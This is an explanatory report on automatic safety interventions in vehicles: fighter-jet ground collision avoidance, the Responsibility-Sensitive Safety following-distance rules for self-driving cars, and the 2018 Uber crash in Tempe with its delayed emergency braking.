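The design has two parts, a monitor that looks for collisions and a controller that flies the escape. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source versions, describes both. Together they work as follows:

1. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take if the escape began now.
2. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in an onboard terrain database.
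3. If the path clears the ground, the pilot keeps control.
4. At the instant the path touches the terrain, the autopilot takes over. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of normal gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot has control again.

The monitor tests the escape path rather than the aircraft's current path, so an F-16 can dive straight at a hillside without triggering the system as long as a pull-up would still clear the hill. The arrangement resembles a Simplex system, with the pilot as the advanced controller and the autopilot as the fallback.

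Fighters climb so well that one escape manoeuvre is enough. Slower aircraft climb poorly but can turn tightly, so their versions of the system choose between a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. In principle, having three options also lets the system wait longer, since it needn't act while any of them would still avoid the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot from the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the diving F-16 upright and began to pull up. The student then regained consciousness and pulled up harder. Pilots can override the system at any point.

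### Why avoiding the ground came third

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give the design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.
2. Do not impede, which other engineers call "do not interfere". The system must not disturb the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

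This order determines what the system does when it is uncertain. If it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, it inhibits itself, because a pull-up in an inverted aircraft would fly it into the ground. It also does nothing if it cannot establish that a collision is imminent. A factory interlock, by contrast, stops the machine under uncertainty. That works for a press, which is safe once it has stopped, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

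The FAA VAIL Project gives two reasons for ranking non-interference above collision avoidance. Pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, and it can't protect them once it's off. Needless fly-ups can also distract or disorient pilots, and many ground collisions begin that way.

Auto GCAS was meant to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. A more cautious version that could prevent all of them would prevent fewer crashes overall if pilots switched it off on more than 2% of the flights that needed it. Pilots probably would switch it off that often, because it would interrupt them most during low, aggressive flying, where the danger is greatest.

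The designers gave up some protection in return. The system does nothing in some cases where an escape might have worked, such as when its attitude readings are suspect. Because it acts so late, an error in the terrain map or the measured height can leave too little room to escape. Pilots can also switch it off.

### Finding the point at which pilots would pull up

To avoid interfering, the system must not act before a competent pilot would. Earlier efforts defined "too early" by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS engineers used time. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second over flat ground with its wings level, and can go straight into a 5 G pull.

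| | 10° dive | 30° dive |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 35 m/s | 100 m/s |
| Height lost in the pull-up | 15 m | 137 m |
| Time to spare if the system acts at 200 m | 5.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Height at which 1 second is left to spare | 50 m | 237 m |

A system that triggers at a fixed height of 200 metres would barely avoid the ground in the steep dive, and in the shallow dive it would take control from a pilot who still had more than five seconds to spare.

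Lyons and colleagues describe how engineers measured in flight when the system should act. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so that the engineers could tell when someone had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The team used the term "nuisance budget" for the interval in which the system has to act, which starts when a recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would clear the ground.

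Pilots accepted a recovery if it used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability and started neither too early nor too late. A gentle pull-up has to begin sooner, so pilots tend to regard it as unnecessary. A single equation could approximate the timing for all aircraft, because the differences between them affect only how hard each can pull up.

### What test pilots said about trusting it

Lyons and colleagues also studied why pilots came to trust the system. Fifteen experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base answered an online survey about their attitudes and experience. The researchers used the answers to prepare interviews of 20 to 60 minutes, then looked for common themes in the transcripts.

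The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its manoeuvre, a wings-level pull at 5 G, is the one their own training calls for. Finally, a pair of chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as a possible collision approaches, which lets pilots anticipate a takeover.

The study had no comparison group, and its participants were test pilots, who had far more exposure to the system than ordinary squadron pilots. The research team included staff of the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, which had helped develop Auto GCAS. The study can show what these pilots considered important, but it did not measure how often anyone switched the system off.

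Lyons and colleagues also worried about too much trust. Pilots who believed the system would always help might fly more recklessly, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. There is a similar concern about train crews who treat PTC's speed limit as the whole rule. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they did before.

Ordinary pilots were sceptical at first. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), an article in an Air Force safety magazine, quotes an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center who had worked with pilots for 18 years. At first he heard "I don't like the computer flying my airplane", but later pilots asked him when their own aircraft would get the system. This is his impression, and he had advocated for the system. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the Arizona squadron's checklist includes checking that the system is on, so leaving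 it on is the default.

Pilots may have been easier to persuade than senior officers on the ground. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the system, recalls pilots reasoning that if they had only a split second left, they clearly did not understand the situation and should not be in control.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

By the latest Air Force count, from 2022, the system had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist still gave those figures in November 2025. Cremedas reported 15 people saved when the count was 11 F-16s and three F-22s, so the twelfth F-16 would bring the number of people to at least 16.

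Counting saves requires some judgement, because nobody knows whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin considered only one definite.

The absence of crashes is better evidence that pilots leave the system on. The FAA VAIL Project reports that, in more than eight years, no F-16 had flown into the ground since getting Auto GCAS. If pilots had switched it off a quarter of the time, at random, there would be about a 3% chance that it was on during all 12 F-16 emergencies. This estimate assumes that all 12 were genuine saves, and it doesn't rule out pilots switching the system off on low-risk flights.

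The evidence that the F-16 system is reliable comes from testing and service, not from a mathematical proof. Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. If those fly-ups were a fair sample of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But they were planned, and they tested whether a recovery works once it starts. The 98% target is for the share of past crashes that the system could have prevented.

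The engineers also tested for interference. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes the last flight, when a Lockheed engineer on board saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering the system.

### Warnings that pilots silence

Older systems only warn the pilot, and many aircraft still have nothing more. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology at the time, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them.

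A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery because the pilot needs time to notice it, understand it and react. If that takes five seconds, the warning in the example above must sound at about 190 metres in the shallow dive and 640 metres in the steep one. An automatic system with one second to spare can wait until 50 metres in the shallow dive and 237 metres in the steep one. The warning therefore sounds in many more situations that the pilot has under control. Auto GCAS takes more authority from the pilot than a warning does, but it can intervene much less often.

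Civil pilots can silence the alerts from their terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) with an inhibit switch. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has warned them against this, Walsh reports in *Don’t Mute Aural TAWS Alerts, FAA Warns Pilots*. Some pilots consider the alerts a nuisance, and inhibited alerts contributed to fatal accidents, including a crash in Alaska in 2015. The warnings have made flying much safer, but about 40 aircraft a year still fly into terrain.

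The FAA recommended that operators check whether their training covers the proper use of the switch. This doesn't remove pilots' reason for using it. Someone applying the method that German insurers developed for machine guards would start by asking why the alerts sound on normal flights.

### The Navy follows

The US Navy and Marine Corps are now adding automatic recovery to aircraft that already had warnings. Their version for older F/A-18 Hornets sounds an alarm first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports 64 test flights, 16 of them flown over desert and mountains solely to check for false warnings and needless recoveries. The tests found only minor anomalies, and the Navy planned to begin installing the system in 2026.

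The request came from the Marine pilots and test teams, who had seen the system save F-16s and had lost several Hornets between 2010 and 2016. Newer Navy jets went without the system for longer. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), Congress had called for safety improvements in its defence act for 2019, but the Navy did little about them until 2025. The Navy acknowledges in its budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. So for years the Navy, which owned the aircraft, was the obstacle to a safeguard that pilots were asking for.

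### A version for light aircraft

It is harder to keep such a system from interfering with the pilot in a small civil aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), an FAA-sponsored evaluation, tested a NASA design tuned for light aircraft. The researchers measured protection and nuisance separately.

To measure protection, they built an autopilot to fly the recoveries and simulated more than 60,000 conditions. The system prevented a collision in 98.5% of them. To measure how often it would take over needlessly, they calculated its response to position data that aircraft had broadcast on more than 8,000 real flights, over 3,000 hours in all. It would have taken over needlessly on more than 30% of the flights, especially around airports.

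That is roughly one affected flight for every 75 minutes in the air. The problem near airports is understandable, because a monitor that compares only flight paths and terrain will have trouble telling the deliberate descent of a landing from an accident. Fighter pilots probably wouldn't have tolerated a system like this, and there is little reason to expect private pilots to be more patient.

The protection figure is close to the F-16 system's 98% target, although the two measure different things. According to the evaluation, the light-aircraft version needs further tuning to reduce the nuisance, even though it would look ready for service on protection alone. The evaluation does not establish how much protection would remain after that tuning. It also used recorded flights, so it could not show how pilots would respond to a takeover.

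### An attempt to guarantee both

Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, tried to bring the do-not-interfere requirement into a controller with a mathematical safety guarantee. They call a recovery nuisance-free if it meets two conditions:

- At its closest point to the ground, the aircraft is exactly at the edge of a set buffer, neither inside it nor farther away.
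- Until then, at least one control input, such as the pitch command, is at its maximum.

By this definition, clearing the ground by more than the buffer is a fault, but the definition does not cover every false intervention. A recovery could meet both conditions and still be unnecessary if the terrain map showed a hill that was not there.

The design uses a control barrier function, here b = h − (h_T + h_b), where h is the aircraft's altitude, h_T the height of the terrain and h_b the buffer. The pitch command changes the rate of climb before it changes the height, so the safety condition includes the second derivative of b:

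b″ + k₁b′ + k₀b ≥ 0

With fixed constants k₁ and k₀, this condition produces the kind of recovery that pilots dislike. In a steady dive, the controller first intervenes at a height above the buffer equal to the rate of descent times k₁/k₀. If an engineer sets the constants so that this height is 137 metres in the 30° dive, it is about 47 metres in the 10° dive, where 15 would be enough. The condition also allows the controller to ease the aircraft out of its descent instead of pulling up as hard as it can.

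Altunkaya and Ozkol therefore vary the barrier function's behaviour with pitch angle, bank angle and airspeed, using settings optimised in advance. A second set of barrier functions checks each command against limits on angle of attack, G-force and bank, so that the recovery does no harm. Predicting whole trajectories takes a lot of computing and often forces designers to simplify the flight model, but this method does not need to do it.

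In simulations of an F-16, the system recovered from 499 of 500 random dives. Altunkaya and Ozkol credit this to their "formally safety-proven approach", but the failed dive must have fallen outside the proof's assumptions, perhaps because it began too low for any recovery. Kim's criticism of unchecked barrier functions is also relevant, because limits on angle of attack and G-force reduce the control available to satisfy the barrier condition. The barrier-function theorem concerns staying above the buffer. The optimised settings determine whether recoveries are also late and hard enough to satisfy pilots, and Altunkaya and Ozkol tested those settings in simulation, without pilots.

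## Provable following distances for self-driving cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for self-driving cars, with a proof that if every car on the road obeys them, no car's driving decisions will cause an accident. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published the rules in 2017. Their best-known part is a formula for the distance a car must keep from the one in front. Under cautious assumptions about brakes, the formula gives gaps so large that other drivers would readily move into them. Engineers can shorten the gaps without changing the proof by assuming better brakes.

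### What the rules promise

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that test driving alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe enough. They estimate that there is about one death per million hours of human driving, and think society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that level of safety would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

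RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident. No proof can guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a busy motorway can do nothing if another car steers into it. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, under which drivers must allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything that could physically happen. Under RSS, a car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited and prevent any accident it can without causing another. The guarantee covers the car's decisions, not failed brakes or a camera that misses another car.

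Mobileye's team also wanted the rules to be useful, meaning that a car should not drive so defensively that it blocks traffic. The designers of Auto GCAS had a similar aim and measured when pilots would pull up. In RSS, by contrast, how defensively a car drives depends on the numbers that engineers put into the formula.

### Deriving the distance

Call the speeds of the rear and front cars v_r and v_f, and their braking rates b_r and b_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and can accelerate at up to a. The worst case goes like this:

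1. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. It stops after v_f²/(2b_f).
2. The rear car has not yet responded and is accelerating as hard as it can. During the response time it covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes at b_r and covers another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) before it stops.

The rear car stays behind the front car if the gap makes up the difference between their stopping distances. The minimum gap is therefore:

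d_min = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Apart from the last term, the formula is the same as the one in the first section for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car needs to stop.

The formula compares only the final positions of the cars, so the proof must also show that they don't collide earlier. Hasuo (2022) does this in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* by checking each possible pattern of the two speeds. If the front car brakes harder than the rear car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula rules out a collision at both moments.

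When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. As with a fallback controller, a short induction then extends the guarantee to the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to give a computer-checked proof that the rule is safe and optimal along the direction of travel.

With any shorter gap, the worst case would end in a collision, so all the caution in the following distance comes from the proof's assumptions.

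### One assumption and 39 metres

Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) for the rear car's acceleration, 4 m/s² for its braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's braking. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the rear car covers about 9 metres before it responds and 117 metres while braking. The front car needs 56 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is about 70 metres, which takes 2.3 seconds to drive at that speed.

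If engineers assume that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 78 metres and the gap to about 31 metres, or 1 second. The table shows how much other assumptions change the gap at the same speed.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 m | 2.3 s |
| Rear car brakes at 5 m/s² | 46 m | 1.5 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 31 m | 1.0 s |
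| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 81 m | 2.7 s |
| Front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 89 m | 3.0 s |
| Front car stops instantly | 126 m | 4.2 s |

The theorem is true in every row, but a distance of 31 metres is guaranteed safe only if the car can actually brake at 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², in the worst case it would hit the car in front at about 16 metres per second, nearly 60 km/h, even though its software had kept the distance the formula required.

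The two braking rates would also feel different to passengers. Hasuo describes b_r as the hardest comfortable braking. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation by the engineering association's working group on such assumptions. A following distance based on braking at 6 m/s² is shorter because it assumes the car will make an emergency stop if needed.

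Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off in 2017, writing that assuming the front car can brake very hard makes the model sounder but the driving extremely defensive. They wanted regulators to set the values for such assumptions, and regulators have set some. For example, a German regulation lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to the same IEEE presentation.

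When Intel published an open-source RSS library, it had to choose parameter values. Its *Parameter Discussion* suggests braking rates of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, a rule of thumb from German driving schools, but notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². It also suggests a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s² as a conservative start. At 30 metres per second, these values give a gap of 116 metres, more than twice the 54 metres that German drivers learn to keep at that speed. Intel warns that a large difference between the two braking rates makes the car drive very defensively and leaves it unable to take part in dense traffic.

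The same difficulty arises with sideways distances. RSS requires cars in neighbouring lanes to stay far enough apart that neither could drift into the other before responding. For a 2-metre car in a 3-metre lane, Intel calculates that equal limits on sideways acceleration and braking would have to be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would then take almost 8 seconds. The library therefore assumes that cars can brake sideways four times as hard as they accelerate.

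### Comparisons with human driving

A rule of thumb among German drivers is to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used RSS to find dangerous moments in recordings of German motorway traffic. It set the rear car's braking rate at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance would roughly match this rule. With the other values unchanged, a rate of 4 m/s² would have required 88 metres at 100 km/h. The recordings came from *The highD Dataset* (2018), which contains 16.5 hours of drone video and more than 45,000 km of driving.

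That is a reasonable way to decide which gaps left by human drivers to call dangerous, but it would be a poor way to set up a self-driving car, because drivers' habits do not show how hard a particular car can brake on a particular road. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) also fits the parameters to human behaviour, using both safe and dangerous driving recorded in Los Angeles.

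Long gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If 5-metre cars travel at 30 metres per second, one lane carries about 1,440 an hour with 70-metre gaps and 3,000 with 31-metre gaps. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) cite earlier findings that RSS leads to long following distances and less efficient traffic.

In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied 6,146 episodes of car-following, including 223 near-crashes, from recordings of ordinary drivers on Shanghai freeways. They replaced the human driver with a standard car-following controller that also obeyed RSS, and found that RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. However, they considered the original rule overly conservative.

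The modified rule gave higher average speeds and shorter gaps. With one of the controllers, it also raised the average minimum time to collision in most near-crashes from 1.65 seconds to 4.08 seconds. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. These results were calculated from recorded traffic, so they cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a more cautious car.

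### Cars that move into the gap

A common objection to safe distances is that other drivers will fill them. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves into the 70-metre gap and leaves 32 metres between it and the self-driving car. Under RSS, the self-driving car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until it has slowed to about 25 metres per second. By then it has opened another gap, which another driver may move into. If its engineers had assumed braking of 6 m/s², 32 metres would have been enough and the car would not have had to react.

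In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch tested this objection on 2005 recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on a highway and a boulevard in the United States. Using a provably safe distance similar to the one in RSS, they checked whether each vehicle's following distance was safe for a human who needs 2 seconds to respond, and whether it would be safe for a computer that needs 0.3 seconds.

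| Share of observations with an unsafe gap | Human, 2 s | Computer, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Boulevard, following | 51.6% | 3.3% |
| Highway, following | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Boulevard, just after a car moves in | 48.3% | 10.6% |
| Highway, just after a car moves in | 78.6% | 14.1% |

The shares exclude gaps more than five times the safe distance. Althoff and Lösch conclude that a self-driving car could keep a safe distance and still fit in with traffic. They found that drivers often move into gaps that are already unsafe, so a shorter gap would not reliably keep them out.

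The result depends heavily on how hard the cars are assumed to brake. Althoff and Lösch assume that every vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², reasoning that tyres grip a given road about equally well. When both cars travel at the same speed, their braking distances cancel, so the safe gap is just the distance the rear car covers during its response time. At 30 m/s this is 9 metres, whereas RSS requires 70 metres with the same response time and Hasuo's braking rates.

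Their study therefore shows that a car can follow safely at ordinary distances if it is allowed to brake as hard as the car in front, but not that a car limited to comfortable braking could do so. The difference in braking matters less in slow traffic, because braking distances grow with the square of speed. With Hasuo's values, the required gap at 10 metres per second is only 11 metres.

### Friction, slopes and uncertainty

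*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what information a car would need to use the formula on real roads. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

Their main concern is that neither braking rate is a fixed property of a car. Both are limited by the grip between tyres and road, which changes with ice, water, temperature and the road surface. On a slope, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it downhill. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn, which leaves less for braking. The following car's brakes may be worn, wet or overheated, and the car in front may have better brakes or tyres than those its maker fitted.

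Two cars on the same stretch of road can have different grip. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared tyre track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. An average friction value for that road would be wrong for both cars.

If engineers allow for all of this with one worst-case assumption, the distance becomes absurd. For two cars at 25 metres per second and a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculated these minimum gaps (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²):

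| Front car brakes at | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| more than 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

A rear car on ice needs a following distance of about 700 metres, which other road users would hardly tolerate on a warm summer day. But a car that always assumes dry pavement has no guarantee of safety on ice. Koopman and colleagues reject putting probabilities into the equations, because that would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also reject choosing a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, because that hides the problem.

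They also found collisions that the formula misses. Althoff and Lösch give an example of the same effect. A car travelling at 30 m/s is 20 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 3 m/s², and the rear car responds after 1 second and brakes at 10 m/s². The cars would collide after about 1.8 seconds, while both were still moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is 12 metres short of the front car's.

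The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. The theorem is therefore still correct, but it does not cover software that applies the formula when the rear car has better brakes. An engineer who keeps raising b_r to shorten the gap eventually reaches this case. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition for it: the rear car must stay behind the front car throughout the manoeuvre.

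### Refinements to the rule

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing road conditions into many small regions, which they call micro operational design domains. One might cover a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a steep road with possible ice. Engineers would prove a distance safe for the worst case within each region, and the car would switch between regions as conditions change. In near-freezing weather, for example, it would switch to a more restrictive region before reaching a bridge. A manufacturer could start with a car that is very cautious almost everywhere and add less restrictive regions once engineers had validated them.

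This keeps the proof and removes most of the unnecessary distance, but it adds the assumption that the car has recognised the right region. Koopman and colleagues accept that this may at first look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that uncertainty is easier to manage when it is confined to the choice of region. That seems right, but the car's overall safety then depends on how often it mistakes ice for wet asphalt, which the RSS proof cannot establish.

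The original rule allows for the possibility that the rear car accelerates at its maximum during the response time, even if it is cruising. Hassanin and colleagues instead use the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier and add a small gap for when the cars are standing still. With Intel's suggested values, a car cruising at 30 metres per second would need a following distance of about 86 metres instead of 116, before adding the standstill gap.

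Intel had considered a similar change for its library and decided against it, because the software would have to know about every acceleration, including unintended ones such as rolling down a slope, and because a legal minimum distance might apply whatever the car intended to do. Hassanin and colleagues say that their change does not affect safety, and it performed well in their recorded near-crashes. But the original proof no longer covers a car that starts to accelerate just before the one in front brakes.

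*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposes a driver-assistance system that brakes gently as soon as the gap is too short. Ordinary emergency braking waits until a second or two before a collision, because a false intervention at full force is frightening and could cause a rear-end crash. Gentle braking makes false interventions less harmful, so engineers can make the system more sensitive. The paper adjusts the safe distance for the slower build-up of braking, so the proof still holds. The driver can switch the system off.

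Mobileye's team estimates that this would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The figure comes from assuming that the system fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations, not from a trial. The team also expects most drivers not to mind mild interventions. But fighter pilots preferred a recovery that was late and forceful, and many drivers habitually follow closely, so some might well turn the system off.

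*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) extends the rule to cars that send some of their planning to a remote computer over a mobile network. Offloading this planning saves energy and computing power on board but lengthens the response time. In Hasuo's example, an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds would raise the minimum gap from 70 to 93 metres.

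Their car uses the remote computer while the gap is safe for the longer response time. If the gap becomes too short for that but is still long enough for the car to switch back to its own planner and respond, the car prepares to switch. If the gap shrinks further, it switches and brakes. The team tested the method in simulation and on a real test car at Ulm University. The method lets the car keep a shorter distance when its response is faster, but the car uses the remote computer less often.

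### What IEEE 2846 standardised

In April 2022 IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind models such as RSS. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. These assumptions concern properties such as speed, heading, braking capability and response time (IEEE, 2021). The working group had reviewed RSS and rival models.

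The standard does not make RSS compulsory. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Weast, who chaired the working group, described the standard as technology neutral and a "minimum bar and baseline" for governments. According to the scope statement on the group's page, IEEE's *WG*, it does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on finding and validating values for the assumptions. Two developers could therefore both consider the braking of the car in front, as the standard requires, and arrive at very different following distances.

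Control of the work has passed from Intel to other companies. IEEE (2022) reports that Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair when Weast stepped down in 2022. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Uber and Nvidia. Mobileye is not one of the eight, though it could be one of four non-voting companies that the list does not name. In May 2026 the group published an amendment covering more scenarios and road users.

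### Who uses RSS in 2026

Mobileye still promotes RSS as a way to program a self-driving car, and its *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* says that a Chinese industry alliance based a standard on the rules in 2019. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that RSS was running in Intel and Mobileye's test fleet.

Mobileye's more recent announcements concern its self-driving system as a whole. Mobileye (2026) says that the certification body TÜV SÜD reviewed its safety management for a year and recommended it in March as meeting EU requirements. The review covered the company's processes and responsibilities, and the announcement does not mention RSS. In September Mobileye (2026) claimed, citing data from the licensing authority, that vehicles with its system hold more than 60% of the valid German permits for testing highly automated cars. In June it had announced that it would set up its own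 robotaxi business.

Nvidia has its own model, the Safety Force Field. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues make a promise much like Mobileye's, that a car using the model will not contribute to an unsafe situation and that there would be no collisions if all road users had the same guarantee. They say the model still allows lane changes in congested traffic. Waymo, Zoox and the other developers in the IEEE group have shown an interest in common assumptions by joining, but membership does not mean that their cars follow the RSS formula.

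It is unclear how cautious the rule is in practice, even for Mobileye. The company's page explains the following distance but doesn't give the braking rates its cars assume, so a reader cannot tell whether they would stay 70 metres or 31 metres back at motorway speed.

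## Uber and Waymo: cautious behaviour switched off or loosened

Before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber had limited emergency braking in its self-driving test cars, and in 2025 Waymo acknowledged making its driverless taxis less hesitant. Both companies were trying to avoid needless interventions, but the consequences were very different. The behaviour they changed was cautious, but it was not backed by a theorem, as Mobileye's following distances are.

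### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

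| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
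| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicts a collision and begins to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

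The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and failing to supervise its operators.

### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then did the following:

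1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but no alert sounded.
2. If the hazard was still there and the car could avoid it within the two limits, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If the car could no longer avoid the collision, an alert sounded and the car slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

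Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could have made the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The NTSB does not report how often false alarms occurred. Uber had some reason to worry about sudden stops, because its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. How many of these 25 followed needless braking is unknown.

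The one-second delay made the third step more likely. At 43 miles per hour a car travels about 19 metres in a second, so a collision it could still avoid at the start of the delay may be unavoidable by the end. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be reasonable in a system still under development, but it objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable.

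Like Uber's software, Auto GCAS waits until late to avoid false interventions, but it then pulls the aircraft up hard. Uber's software left the emergency to a person it had not warned.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software predicted the collision. If it had started braking at once instead of after the delay, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39. If braking could also have built up at the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

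Recognising the woman earlier would have helped far more. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and braking at less than 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. The software would not have suppressed such braking, which is well below the emergency threshold. Uber later replayed the sensor data through a newer version of its software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before.

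### The Volvo's own emergency brakes

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the companies said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. They did not cite false alarms, so this part of the case is not evidence that engineers remove safeguards for being too cautious.

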